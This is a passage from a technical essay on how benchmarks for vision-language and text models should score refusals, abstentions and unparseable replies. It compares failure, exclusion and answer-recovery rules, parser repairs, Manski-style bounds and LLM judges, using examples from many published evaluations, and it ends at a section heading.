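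The same placeholder also led to non-answers from InternVL2.5-1B, a much smaller open model. With one role-play prompt, its accuracy on the MMStar benchmark fell from 50.0% to 28.7%, and Ismithdeen and colleagues trace the drop to replies that consisted of "$LETTER" itself. Those replies scored zero, while the other model got a revised prompt and an exemption. A uniform failure rule, with the same prompts for every model, would have avoided this unequal treatment.

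Even then, 28.7% would not have been a good measure of what InternVL2.5-1B can see, because the model scored 50.0% on the same images and questions when only the prompt was different.

### Metrics that give partial credit

Under exact match, a refusal nearly always scores zero anyway. Metrics that give partial credit need an explicit rule:

score = metric(reply, reference) if the reply contains a usable answer, otherwise 0

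Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, uses a rule of this kind for questions about long conversations. Eywa is a memory system for AI agents, and the tests contain only text, but the scoring problem is the same. The underlying metric is an F1 score for word overlap. With ŷ for the reply and y* for the reference, refusal-aware F1 is:

RA-F1 = F1(ŷ, y*) if ŷ is not a refusal, otherwise 0

Joshi needed this rule because of how the scorer for LoCoMo, one of the benchmarks, handled refusals. It could give credit for a refusal if the reference answer did not appear word for word in the text that the memory system had retrieved. That makes sense for the 446 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions that are adversarial, which a model should refuse to answer. But on the other 1,540, the retrieved text may contain the answer in different words. If the reference is "her sister" and the text mentions "Anna's sibling", a model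 could refuse and still get credit for a question it should have answered.

As printed, the formula gives zero to every refusal, including correct refusals of adversarial questions. Joshi says in the text that the zero is meant only for answerable questions. VQA needs the same restriction when the reference is a reply such as "unclear". Joshi uses the metric to diagnose problems with the system, but bases the main LoCoMo results on a judge's ratings.

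In VQA, word overlap can cause the problem even if the scorer has no special rule for refusals. In the previous section's umbrella example, the correct reply "a red umbrella" scored 0.46 on ROUGE-L and a short refusal scored 0.53. On 100 questions with similar references, a model that answered every one correctly in this terse style would average 0.46. If it refused 20 of them instead, as-is scoring would raise its average to 0.47, while refusal-aware scoring would lower it to 0.37.

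For BERTScore, the evaluator has to assign non-answers a zero after rescaling. Whichever metric the evaluator uses, the code has to detect refusals, which exact match did not require. If it misclassifies a hedged but correct answer as a refusal, that answer scores zero.

### When the parser is at fault

The premise about format is the weakest of the four. If a reply contains an answer but the parser cannot read it, marking the reply wrong penalizes the model for a fault in the evaluator's code.

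An extreme example comes from *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks for language models, mainly in English and Korean. The BenchHub team told the models, in both languages, to put their final answer in a LaTeX box, and counted a reply as wrong if the code could not extract an answer. For Gemma-3-4B-It, a small open model from Google, extraction failed on 13.33% of the English replies and 97.99% of the Korean ones.

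Under the failure rule, a model's score cannot exceed its coverage. Gemma's coverage in Korean was 2.01%, the share of its replies that contained a box, so it could have scored at most 2.01% even if every answer had been right. The other replies failed because the answer was not where the code looked for it.

The measured failure rates depended heavily on the parser. When the team improved the Korean parser, using the extraction procedure of an older Korean benchmark, and scored the same replies again, Gemma's failure rate fell from 98% to 1.14%. The rate for Olmo-3-1025-7B, another open model, fell from 66.77% to 14.81%, and every model ended up below 15%. Another breakdown in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, probably from an intermediate version of the parser, lists 43.40% of Gemma's Korean replies as unreadable.

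The team had a reason for its original scoring. The instruction was the same in both languages, so the large gap suggests that Gemma was worse at following instructions in Korean. Other models didn't have this difficulty. Qwen3-14B, for example, used the box in 99.89% of its Korean replies. A developer whose software reads only the box would want to know about Gemma's failure, but one who wants to know whether Gemma can answer questions in Korean would learn almost nothing from a score below 2%. Reporting the format failures as a separate rate would help both developers.

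JMed48k shows a smaller version of the problem. Two medical models, MedGemma 4B and Hulu-Med 4B, scored below chance on questions whose options were images, partly because, according to Xun and colleagues, they often replied with digits, Japanese characters or labels that were not among the options. Some of those replies may have been attempts to name an option. A "2" where the options run from A to E could mean B, but the parser rejects it and the failure rule counts it as wrong.

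### Repair the parser, then count the rest

Defenders of the failure rule can accept all this and still argue that the evaluator should first repair the parser, then count any replies it still can't parse as wrong. On this view, Gemma's 97.99% is evidence of a bad parser, which would produce strange results under any scoring rule. Under the exclusion rule, for instance, Gemma's Korean score would have depended on only the 2% of replies that contained a box.

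BenchHub provides some evidence that this works. After the repair, the team read ten of the remaining failures for each model, 160 in all, and found only two in which the parser had missed a valid answer. The others contained irrelevant explanations, repeated the answer options or gave no answer. If the sample is typical, nearly all the remaining failures were correctly scored as zero.

The repair also hardly changed the rankings. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. This supports the comparison as a whole more than any single model's result, because a correlation can stay high while one model's score is badly wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that most of the small difference came from correcting Gemma's rank.

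How much a repair helps depends on the cause of the failures. A better parser would fix most of Llama's failures on ScienceQA, but only a minority of the failures on MMAD, where the models usually had not chosen an option.

A parser repaired to accept more patterns will sometimes extract an answer the model did not give, such as the letter of an option that the model discusses and then rejects. The BenchHub team could not have found such errors in its sample, which included only replies from which the parser had extracted nothing. Evaluators who repair a parser should therefore also read some of the replies it accepts, as Ismithdeen and colleagues did when they compared extracted letters with human readings. They must then run the repaired parser on every model's replies, including those of models that had few failures before, or the repair will favour some models over others.

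## The case for leaving non-answers out of the average

Supporters of the exclusion rule, which removes non-answers and averages the remaining scores, want a benchmark to measure what a model can see and work out. If a provider's filter blocks a request, the model may never process the image, so the outcome contains no information about its ability. If the model declines because of a policy against identifying people, the outcome shows what the policy forbids. Scoring either case as an error mixes ability with policy in one number, which then changes whenever the provider adjusts its filter, even if the model stays the same.

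*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) provides an extreme example. This text-only benchmark hides a logic puzzle in a bundle of invented documents and scores how many of its facts a model recovers. A content filter blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and the model answered only 14. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on those 14, several of which were among the hardest in the set. Its average over all 600 attempts, counting non-answers as zero, was 0.023. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the filter did not block, scored 0.680, but this gap is not good evidence that Haiku is the better puzzle solver. Eisner argues that the filter blocks the input and does not reflect the model's capability, and flags such low scores as lower bounds.

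Some policy refusals also look arbitrary. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4V refused 4 of 20 questions sampled from GQA, a visual reasoning benchmark. The paper attributes the model's low GQA score to these refusals. The sample is too small to estimate a refusal rate. One question the model refused in the study asked what a person "that is not male" was standing on, and a zero for that reply is weak evidence of whether the model could recognize the ground.

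Evaluators sometimes count blocked answers against a model even when they think the filter was wrong. In *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025), a policy filter stopped GPT-4o from answering 76 questions about videos. The evaluators had checked the material and thought violations very unlikely, but they still scored the empty replies as incorrect. That makes sense if the score is meant to describe the service, since blocking harmless questions makes it worse for users.

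The argument from ability applies to policy refusals and provider blocks. It is much weaker for abstentions, because failing to tell what a picture shows is evidence about a model's ability. *Visual Riddles* (2024) is a multiple-choice test with a "cannot determine" option. Leaving out the replies that chose this option raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 38% to 48%. When the models received a hint, however, the share of replies choosing the option fell from 12% to 3% for GPT-4 and from 20% to 12% for Gemini. The models had evidently been choosing it partly because they lacked something they needed to answer.

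An evaluator can therefore exclude refusals from the average and keep abstentions. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how vision-language models describe cultural objects, calculates accuracy twice, first leaving out only refused image requests and then also leaving out "unknown" predictions.

### No value to choose

Excluding non-answers is practical when a benchmark reports several metrics because nobody has to decide what score a non-answer should get. The average is S/A for exact match, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and all three averages cover the same replies.

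The failure rule penalizes refusals differently under each metric. Under exact match, a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under ROUGE-L, wrong answers usually earn some credit (the blue kite scored 0.80), so a zero puts the refusal below nearly all of them. Under BERTScore, the size of the penalty depends on whether the zero is assigned before or after rescaling. As-is scoring has a different problem, which Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Refusal Is Not Scored* for tools that look for bias in text. They call dropping refusals defensible because a tool that has to score a two-word non-answer "returns noise rather than signal".

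Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, removed refusals before they calculated ROUGE and BERTScore for four open models on questions from Reddit. The models' average BERTScore F ranged only from 83.3 to 84.8 on a scale of 100. If refusals had counted as 0, each percentage point of refusals would have lowered a model's average by about 0.84 points. A model that refused two more questions in a hundred than another would have lost about 1.7 points relative to it, which is more than the 1.5-point gap between the best and worst models.

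Exclusion does require code that finds the non-answers, even under exact match, where the failure rule doesn't need it. A refusal that the code misses stays in the average. In one of the two datasets that Kashif and colleagues used, the original search pattern missed 20 refusals because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe.

### How much is missing

If almost every reply contains an answer, the choice of rule hardly matters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical text prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the providers' APIs and chat websites. They excluded refusals and other replies from which they could not extract an answer, which removed only 71 of 102,048 replies. Counting those 71 as wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, while the difference they were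 studying, between API and website, averaged 3.4 points.

Even here, the rule can matter for a single comparison. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% through the website and 91.5% through the API, but only 98.0% of website replies and 99.3% of API replies had an extractable answer. Counting the other replies as wrong would lower the scores to roughly 92.0% and 90.9%, halving the website's lead. The overall rate may also leave out some abstentions. Wang and colleagues say they exclude "not attempted" replies on AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge, yet they list a 100% extraction rate there for every system.

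Many more answers were missing in an older example, *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 12,976 five-option questions about 500 long first-person videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10,842 of the questions and scored 37.3% on those alone, according to a footnote to the results. Another system, in which GPT-4 described each minute of video in words and then answered from the descriptions, scored 25.7% and left only 17 questions unanswered. Chandrasegaran and colleagues name content filtering, privacy concerns and undisclosed factors as reasons why such models decline to answer.

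Gemini's accuracy on all 12,976 questions depends on what one assumes about the 2,134 that it didn't answer:

| Assumed result on the unanswered questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, all questions | Lead over the GPT-4 pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | about 31.2% | about 5.5 points |
| Random guessing among five options | about 34.5% | about 8.8 points |
| As accurate as on the others | 37.3% | 11.6 points |
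| All right | about 47.6% | about 21.9 points |

These figures are approximate because they start from rounded percentages and treat the 37.3% as an average over questions. The published lead of 11.6 points is correct for the whole benchmark only if Gemini would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. If the refusals count as wrong, the lead shrinks by about half.

### Why the refused questions matter

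Let k be coverage, a the accuracy on answered questions (C/A), and r the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it did not answer. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark would be ka + (1 − k)r, so the exclusion rule is off by

a − [ka + (1 − k)r] = (1 − k)(a − r)

The error is zero if nothing is missing or if the model would have done equally well on the missing questions. If it would have done worse on them, exclusion overstates its accuracy. This happened with GPT-5 mini on the Japanese medical exams without images, where its refusals and forced guesses give an error of 0.203 × (62 − 24.5), or 7.6 points. Exclusion could also understate accuracy, for example if a filter blocked every photograph with a person in it and so removed easy questions about jackets along with hard ones.

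Statisticians sort missing data by how it relates to the missing values, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) applies their categories to benchmark replies:

- Data are missing completely at random if every question is equally likely to go unanswered, as with a rate limit that strikes without regard to content. Exclusion then makes the average less precise but does not bias it.
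- Data are missing at random, despite the similar name, if the chance of a gap depends only on things the evaluator knows, such as the topic. The evaluator can then average within each topic and weight the topics by their share of the benchmark.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing result itself, for example because the model declines when it would be wrong. The answered questions alone cannot correct for this.

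The same paper mentions safety refusals as a possible cause of both completely random and non-random gaps, so knowing that a gap is a safety refusal is not enough to tell how much harm excluding it does.

The known cases are far from completely random. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no questions about 55 of the 500 videos in *HourVideo*. At an average of 26 questions per video, those videos account for about 1,430 of its 2,134 missing answers. In *EnigmaForge*, the filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on all 120 puzzles in formal notation but let some of the prose versions through.

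Kashif and colleagues show how excluding refusals can distort a comparison between models. They asked three small open models about social situations involving people with various mental health conditions, using 60 prompts about Americans and 60 about North Koreans. Gemma 3 and Mistral answered every prompt, but Llama 3.1 refused 20 of those about Americans and 43 of those about North Koreans. After exclusion, Llama's average covers 40 replies about Americans and 17 about North Koreans, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two averages, which cover all 120 prompts.

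The main weakness of the exclusion rule is that the remaining questions may not measure ability fairly, even if its supporters are right that a refusal contains no information about ability.

### Bounds

An evaluator who does not want to guess r can let it take every value from 0 to 1. The model's accuracy on the full benchmark then has to lie between

C/N and (C + N − A)/N

The lower bound is the failure-rule score, and the upper bound treats every non-answer as correct. The distance between them is 1 − A/N, the share of questions without an answer. For the model with 1,000 questions, 900 usable answers and 720 correct ones, the bounds are 72% and 82%, and the exclusion-rule score is 80%. The econometrician Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that they are valid with minimal assumptions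 but can be wide when much of the data is missing.

The bounds are still narrow enough to be useful for *HourVideo*. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy lies between about 31.2% and 47.6%, and the GPT-4 pipeline's between about 25.7% and 25.8%. These ranges do not overlap, so Gemini was ahead on the full benchmark however it would have answered the refused questions, and only the size of its lead is uncertain. For Claude Fable 5.1 in *EnigmaForge*, the bounds run from 0.023 to almost exactly 1. They are too wide to rank the model, but they accurately reflect how little 14 answers out of 600 can establish about the whole set.

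Bounds work less well for metrics that give partial credit. If a model averages 0.13 on ROUGE-L over 77% of the questions, its bounds are 0.10 and 0.33. The upper bound assumes a perfect match on the other 23%, though the model rarely comes close to a perfect match. For BERTScore, the evaluator would have to choose a plausible minimum and maximum, which again means assigning values to non-answers.

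Further testing can narrow the range. GPT-5 refused some questions on the medical exams when the images were removed. Depending on whether it would have answered none or all of those correctly, the images added about 11.7 to 22.9 points to its accuracy, assuming that it refused almost nothing when it could see them. Xun and colleagues use forced guesses to narrow this to between 17.0 and 20.1 points. This method requires a model that answers when pressed, so it can't be used for requests that a provider's filter blocks every time.

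### Scoring every model on the same answered questions

Another remedy is to average scores over only the questions that every model answered. All averages then cover the same questions, which removes the mismatch in Llama's case without assigning a value to non-answers. Wang and colleagues do this when they compare each system's API and website scores, using only the items they could score for both. Few replies were missing, so they drop almost no items.

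Other evaluations lose much more. Krishnappa and colleagues kept 11,515 of 15,000 questions, or 76.8%, and most of the dropped ones concerned personal experience, emotion or physical sensation. If ten models each refused a different random 5% of questions, about 60% would be answered by all ten. A single model can also eliminate most of the questions. If *EnigmaForge* scored its 25 models only on the puzzles that all of them answered, at most 14 of 600 would remain. Adding or removing one model changes all the other scores, so results from different papers are no longer comparable.

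Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, encountered this problem within single models. To measure how much images add to accuracy in VQA, they used only the 19,607 of 23,755 cases with complete results for both conditions. GPT-5.5 contributed 805 of these, a subset they describe as small and non-random. That is about a sixth of its questions if the five models had equal shares.

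The common subset also leaves some incentive to decline hard questions. Suppose one model would get 80 of 100 questions right and another would get 90. If the weaker model declines ten questions that it would get wrong and the stronger one gets right, those questions drop out of both models' scores. The two models then tie, with 80 correct answers out of 90 each.

When a paper doesn't report scores on the questions that both models answered, simple arithmetic can sometimes replace them. In *HourVideo*, the GPT-4 pipeline answered about 3,330 questions correctly. Even if Gemini 1.5 Pro also answered all of those questions, the pipeline would have scored only about 31% on the 10,842 questions Gemini answered, at least six points below Gemini's 37.3%.

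### Reporting coverage

The easiest remedy is to report coverage next to the score. Readers can then calculate the failure-rule score and both bounds from the two numbers. *Polytropos* reports coverage and both scores, and uses the fixed-denominator score for its main comparisons.

*SimpleVQA* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions about images, reports the share of correct answers, the share not attempted, and "correct given attempted", which is the exclusion-rule score. It also reports the harmonic mean of the scores with and without exclusion, which simplifies to 2C/(N + A), so each non-answer counts as half a question in the denominator. The model with 720 correct answers would get 75.8%. The formula softens the penalty for declining, but nothing about the refused questions justifies a weight of one half.

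An overall coverage figure cannot show that a model answered most questions about Americans and few about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report the refusal rate before filtering for each group they compare. The equivalent for VQA is to report coverage by type of question or image. Readers can then see whether two models with the same overall coverage answered roughly the same mix of questions and images, and can reweight the results if they did not.

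## The case for recovering an answer before scoring

The failure rule and the exclusion rule both apply to replies from which the pipeline got no usable answer. Supporters of a third view, recovery, point out that many of these replies contain an answer that the parser missed, and they want the pipeline to look for it before any penalty applies. Suppose a question has the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", and a model replies "No." A reader can see that the model chose B, but a parser that accepts only letters finds no answer. The failure rule then gives zero to an answer that may be right, and the exclusion rule discards it.

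The main argument for recovering an answer before scoring is that a VQA score should depend on what the model answered, and the choice of parser doesn't change what a reply means.

The share of replies that need a recovery step varies widely between benchmarks and models. *SSMNBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test about people and objects seen from several viewpoints, sends a reply to a judge only when its rule-based parser fails. The parser failed on 0.08% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and on almost none from the other 16 models. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, the code extracted an option from an average of 99.3% of replies by proprietary models and 95.1% by open models. *VMMU* concludes that formatting explains little of the remaining failures, which is fair for the averages but not for Llama-4-Maverick, where extraction failed on 23% of replies. On the Persian exam questions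 of *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), pattern matching found no answer in about half of all cases.

### From pattern matching to judges

Most pipelines start with pattern matching. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, describe the official parser of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images:

1. Strip punctuation from the end of the reply and add a space on either side.
2. Look for an option letter in parentheses, such as "(B)".
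3. Look for an option letter with a space on each side.
4. If there is still no candidate and the reply is longer than five tokens, look for the full text of an option.
5. If there are several candidates, take the one that occurs last.
6. If there are none, draw an option at random.

This parser can make mistakes before the random draw. The reply "A clearer picture would help, but I can't tell from this one" contains a capital A with a space on each side, so the parser would treat this abstention as a choice of option A.

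Closest-option matching compares the spelling of the reply with that of each option. The function that MMAD uses calculates

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of characters the function can match in order and T is the combined length of the two strings. This is how "The object is a nail." became "Yes". The reply shares an "e" and an "s" with "Yes", for a similarity of 4/24 = 0.17, but only an "o" with "No", for 2/23 = 0.09. MMAD sets no minimum, so a similarity of 0.17 is enough. By the same formula, the refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." would become "No". It shares one character with each option, and "No" wins by 0.050 to 0.049 because it is shorter.

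When a scorer can't find an answer in a reply, it can pick one of the k options at random, which is right about one time in k. It can also assign a default class, which is always the same answer. The official code for POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, defaults to "yes". Nguyen and colleagues wrote their own POPE parser, which labels such replies "unknown" instead.

Option likelihood ignores the text of the reply and looks at the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, use it to track how a model's preference changes as it zooms into parts of an image. They cut off the model's output at a chosen point, add a marker that opens an answer, and compare the scores z of the option letters:

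P(y) = exp(z_y) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

The sum covers only the options, so their probabilities always add up to 1. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for yes/no questions, summing over every spelling of "yes" and every spelling of "no". They chose it because replies such as "yes, it does", or long sentences without a clear yes or no, are hard to parse.

The drawback is that the formula returns an option even when the model was about to refuse. If a model gives a probability of 0.97 to "I", the start of "I'm sorry", 0.02 to "A" and 0.01 to "B", the formula gives A a score of 67%. Zhao and colleagues found two models that produced neither "yes" nor "no" when the image was missing, and left those results out, although the formula could still have scored them.

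The last method is a judge. A judge can extract the answer, which the code then compares with the reference, or it can grade the reply directly. The table shows what each method does with two replies to the question "Is the part defective?", if the options are "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" and the parser reads only letters:

| Method | "No." | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
|---|---|---|
| Letter patterns alone | Nothing found | Nothing found |
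| Closest option | B | B |
| Random choice | A or B | A or B |
| Default class "yes" | A | A |
| Option likelihood | The likelier letter | The likelier letter |
| Judge that extracts answers | B | No answer |

Of the methods here, only a judge that works properly treats both replies as a human reader would. A parser with a pattern for the option texts could do the same, at least for these two replies.

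### The audit of eight graders

To measure how much the fallback matters, Hasan and Lwowski stored one reply per question from each of their five models, then rescored the same replies with only the fallback changed. Any difference in score therefore comes from the fallback.

The effect was largest on MMAD, the industrial inspection benchmark, which has 1,670 questions. Pixtral-12B scored 44.4% when unparsed replies counted as wrong and 65.6% with MMAD's closest-option matching. Llama-3.2-11B rose from 52.2% to 74.1% with the same change. The other three models always gave a clean letter, so their scores did not change.

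Human readers labelled 110 of the MMAD failures and 20 replies that the parser had read successfully. They recorded which option the model chose, or that it chose none or contradicted itself. Two readers agreed on 38 of the 40 replies they both labelled. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same label as the human reader in 127 of the 130 cases.

The models had committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 failures, and to the correct one in 17%, but closest-option matching scored 72% as correct. Most of the 21 to 22 points it added were therefore credit for answers the models never gave. Marking every failure wrong gives too little credit, because it loses the 17%, but the error is much smaller. About a third of the two models' replies were failures, and their average score was about 48% with failures marked wrong and 70% with closest-option matching. If the sample is typical, recovering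 only the answers the models actually gave would have produced an average of about 54%.

One argument for the extra credit is that a rambling model may still be able to identify the correct answer. Hasan and Lwowski tested this by using option likelihood on replies in which the reader had found no single answer. Pixtral gave the correct option the highest likelihood in 26 of 52 cases, the same as guessing, and Llama did so in 24 of 34, which is better than chance. They consider this a weak test because a model can favour a letter for reasons unrelated to the question. On OmniMedVQA, a medical benchmark, Llama's likeliest letter was "A" on 459 of 600 questions, though "A" was correct on only 29%. Llama scored 40.3% there with option likelihood, compared with 56.5% with closest-option matching.

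On PMC-VQA, another medical benchmark, the official code lowered Llama's score because it matches every reply to the closest option, even when the parser has already found a letter. Matching the replies that the parser could not read added 9.7 points to Pixtral's score and 2.0 to Llama's. But overriding letters that the parser had read lowered Llama's score by 21.0 points, because the code changed a correct letter to a different option on 153 of 600 questions. In a sample of 48 Llama replies, the code marked 15 correct answers wrong and credited the model with 4 correct answers it had not given.

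ScienceQA shows how much a single pattern can matter. Llama's score on the same replies depends on the fallback and on whether the parser accepts the parentheses in "The answer is (B)":

| Treatment of Llama's ScienceQA replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Official parser, failures marked wrong | about 14.5% |
| Official parser, random choice on failure | 44.8% |
| Parser that also accepts the parentheses, failures marked wrong | 74.3% |
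| Parser that also accepts the parentheses, random choice on failure | about 80% |

The repaired parser raises the official score by 29.5 points. The random draws had hidden part of the problem, since 44.8% looks like a mediocre model's score, while the 14.5% it would have scored without them would have made most evaluators suspect their code.

The best evidence for recovery comes from MathVista, where a language model tries to extract an answer before falling back on closest-option matching. When Hasan and Lwowski skipped the extraction and matched the raw replies directly, the matching added about 10 points. With extraction, it added only 0.9, because few replies were left to fill in. MathVision marks unparsed replies wrong, so it gave no unearned credit through a fallback even though its parser failed on 54% to 69% of replies. Its scores could still be inaccurate, because some of those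 replies may have stated an answer.

The audit covers only open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the strongest evidence about what models answered comes from yes/no questions. Outside MMAD and ScienceQA, the fallback usually changed scores by 1 to 5 points, and by 8 to 10 for models that gave rambling answers. Changing the fallback alone did not robustly change the models' ranking, although repairing the ScienceQA parser moved Llama from last place to fourth.

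Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks report the non-compliance rate, state which part of the reply the parser searches and which match it keeps, and publish scores under at least two rules. When the result matters, they also recommend having people read a sample of failures, which took them about one person-day per benchmark. They propose marking failures wrong as one rule and closest-option matching as the other. The gap between the two scores indicates how sensitive a result is to the scoring rule, but the true score need not lie between them, as PMC-VQA shows. A score based on a checked extraction step would be more useful as the second number because it estimates what the model answered.

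### Long replies

A parser can also extract the wrong answer without reporting a failure. MMAD's parser found a letter in every reply from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, so the model's non-compliance rate was zero. But the model's reasoning repeats the list of options, and of the scripts that come with MMAD, eleven keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. On identical replies, keeping the last match gives a score of 78.4% and keeping the first gives 68.9%. The last match agreed with the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies that Hasan and Lwowski could compare.

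Taking the last match can also return the wrong answer. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of how models use images while they reason, takes the last whole number from the final line of a reply when the answer is numeric. If a model writes "There are 3 cups, not 4", this rule returns 4. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a test of whether models choose useful physical experiments, one reply ends with the model's decision to stop experimenting. The parser required a letter there, so it took a stray "D" from earlier in the explanation and recorded a decision to measure mass.

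Stricter rules can avoid much of this. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about several images, takes the last explicit answer in the requested format, such as a line that begins with "Answer:", and rejects replies that name several options. Its code does not use the correct answer during extraction. A person who could not see the code's decisions agreed with it on 599 of 600 long replies. Cho, Lee and colleagues scored the replies of 21 models with both this code and the official code of eight benchmarks, and a model's accuracy on a benchmark differed by up to 17.5 points. The largest gap was on EMMA, a reasoning benchmark whose official code can pick up a letter from the middle of the reasoning. On VLM2-Bench, the official code rejected "A)" and numbers written as words, which lowered one model's accuracy by 8.6 points.

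*Learning to Look* shows the most striking effect of a parser on long replies. Zhao and colleagues tested whether extra training had harmed the general abilities of Qwen3-VL-8B. They used VLMEvalKit, a popular scoring package, without a judge, so it marked a multiple-choice reply wrong whenever it failed to extract an answer. The original model scored 0.089 on MMMU, mainly because the code could not parse its step-by-step reasoning.

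They then scored the same stored replies again with rules that look, in order, for:

1. the last explicit answer phrase
2. an option letter in bold
3. an answer on the last non-empty line that VLMEvalKit's own rule accepts
4. the text of exactly one option in the last 300 characters

Replies that still had no answer counted as wrong. Separate rules for open-ended questions allowed a 1% tolerance for numbers. The model's score rose to 0.551, an increase from about 38 correct answers to 234 on the 425 questions used.

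The new rules could have extracted some answers that the model never gave, for example where it mentions an option near the end to reject it. But these errors can't explain most of the increase, because random letters would be right about a quarter of the time on four-option questions, and the model was right on more than half.

The low score would also have ruined Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because a model that had only learned to answer briefly would have seemed to gain dozens of points. Under the new rules, the retrained versions scored between 54.1% and 56.5%, close to the original's 55.1%. Zhao and colleagues applied the same rules to every model, but *AgentVQA* (2026) occasionally adapts its patterns to how a particular model writes its answers. This recovers more answers but could favour the models whose replies the evaluators studied most closely.

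### LAVE

Open-ended questions have no option letters to look for, so a judge often grades the whole reply. LAVE, short for LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation, is an early example, introduced in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. The judge receives the question, the reference answers, the model's reply and eight worked examples, but not the image. It writes a short justification and then a rating: 1 for an incorrect or irrelevant answer, 2 for an ambiguous or incomplete one and 3 for a correct one. The code converts this to a score:

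score = (rating − 1) / 2

A correct answer therefore gets 1, an incomplete one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

The LAVE team compared this score with human ratings of about 22,100 answers from four VQA systems. Five people judged each answer as correct or incorrect. The table gives the rank correlation with their ratings, where 1 would mean that a metric puts the answers in the same order as the people did:

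| Metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.31 |
| METEOR, a word-overlap metric | 0.59 |
| VQA accuracy | 0.60 |
| CIDEr, a metric for captions | 0.64 |
| LAVE with Flan-T5, an open model | 0.65 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 0.69 |

BERTScore did worst by a wide margin in the comparison, which did not include ROUGE. The LAVE team explains that such metrics miss small differences that change the meaning, such as the one between "the man on the left" and "the man on the right".

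When VQA accuracy was wrong, it was usually too strict. On 16.3% of the questions, at least four of the five people accepted an answer that scored below 0.5. It gave a high score to an answer that people rejected on only 1.7%. LAVE recovered many of the missed answers, especially wordy ones and synonyms. For example, it accepted "aquatic" where the references included "water" and "lake".

But the judges were sometimes too lenient. When asked "What is this kind of sink called?", one model answered "sink", and GPT-3.5 accepted it. For some systems that gave more wrong answers, VQA accuracy matched the human ratings at least as well as LAVE did. These judges date from 2023, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

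LAVE's instructions to the judge imply that a refusal should get a rating of 1, and so a score of 0, because a refusal is irrelevant to the question. This is the right score under the failure rule, but wrong answers also get 0, so LAVE scores alone are not enough to calculate coverage. A judge that extracts the answer first separates refusals from wrong answers. Abstentions can be harder to grade because people sometimes accept them. LAVE examined 400 answers that people had accepted and VQA accuracy had rejected, and about 15 of them were just "unknown".

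### Recovering an answer or inventing one

A pipeline recovers an answer if the reply states it and the code or judge only converts it into a form the metric can use, such as by reading "No." as option B. If the reply contains no answer, as in a refusal, the pipeline invents one by assigning an option, even if that option happens to be correct.

Some methods both recover answers and invent them. Closest-option matching turns "No." into B, which is right, but it also turns the refusal into B. Random choice and a default class can only invent answers. Option likelihood measures a preference, which may be worth knowing, but it shouldn't be counted as an answer when the model declined to give one. Inventing answers also hides non-answers from readers, because every question then has a recorded answer and coverage appears to be 100%.

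A judge can also invent an answer, particularly if it can solve the question itself. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models understand text in images, guards against this. For multiple-choice questions, its extractor sees only the reply and the options, and is told not to supply missing answers or correct the model's reasoning. Refusals, error messages and replies without a clear final answer count as incorrect. *MEENA* gives its judge a looser task, which is to infer the selected option when the reply does not state one. The judge also records whether the model said that the image was missing, which at least gives the judge an alternative to naming an option.

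It is not always clear whether a reply contains an answer. "I can't be certain, but the jacket looks red" contains a hedged answer, while "It could be red or brown" mentions the right colour without choosing it. An evaluator can have the extractor copy the words that state the answer, so that a person can check them. The evaluator can also decide in advance to treat a reply that gives two incompatible answers as containing none.

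Asking the model again is different from recovery because it produces a new reply under new instructions. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* replaced the close-ups that models requested with random ones. Some models kept zooming, and many reached the zoom limit without answering. In a second version, the model had to answer when it reached the limit. Accuracy remained well below normal, so the missing answers accounted for only part of the drop. This was useful as an experiment, but adding such replies to an ordinary benchmark score would give one model a second chance that the others did not get.

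Recovery also leaves open how to treat replies that contain no answer. *VISTA-Bench* marks them wrong, while *AgentVQA* skips the question if recovery yields no unambiguous answer. Supporters of either rule can therefore accept recovery as a first step.

### What recovery does for ROUGE and BERTScore

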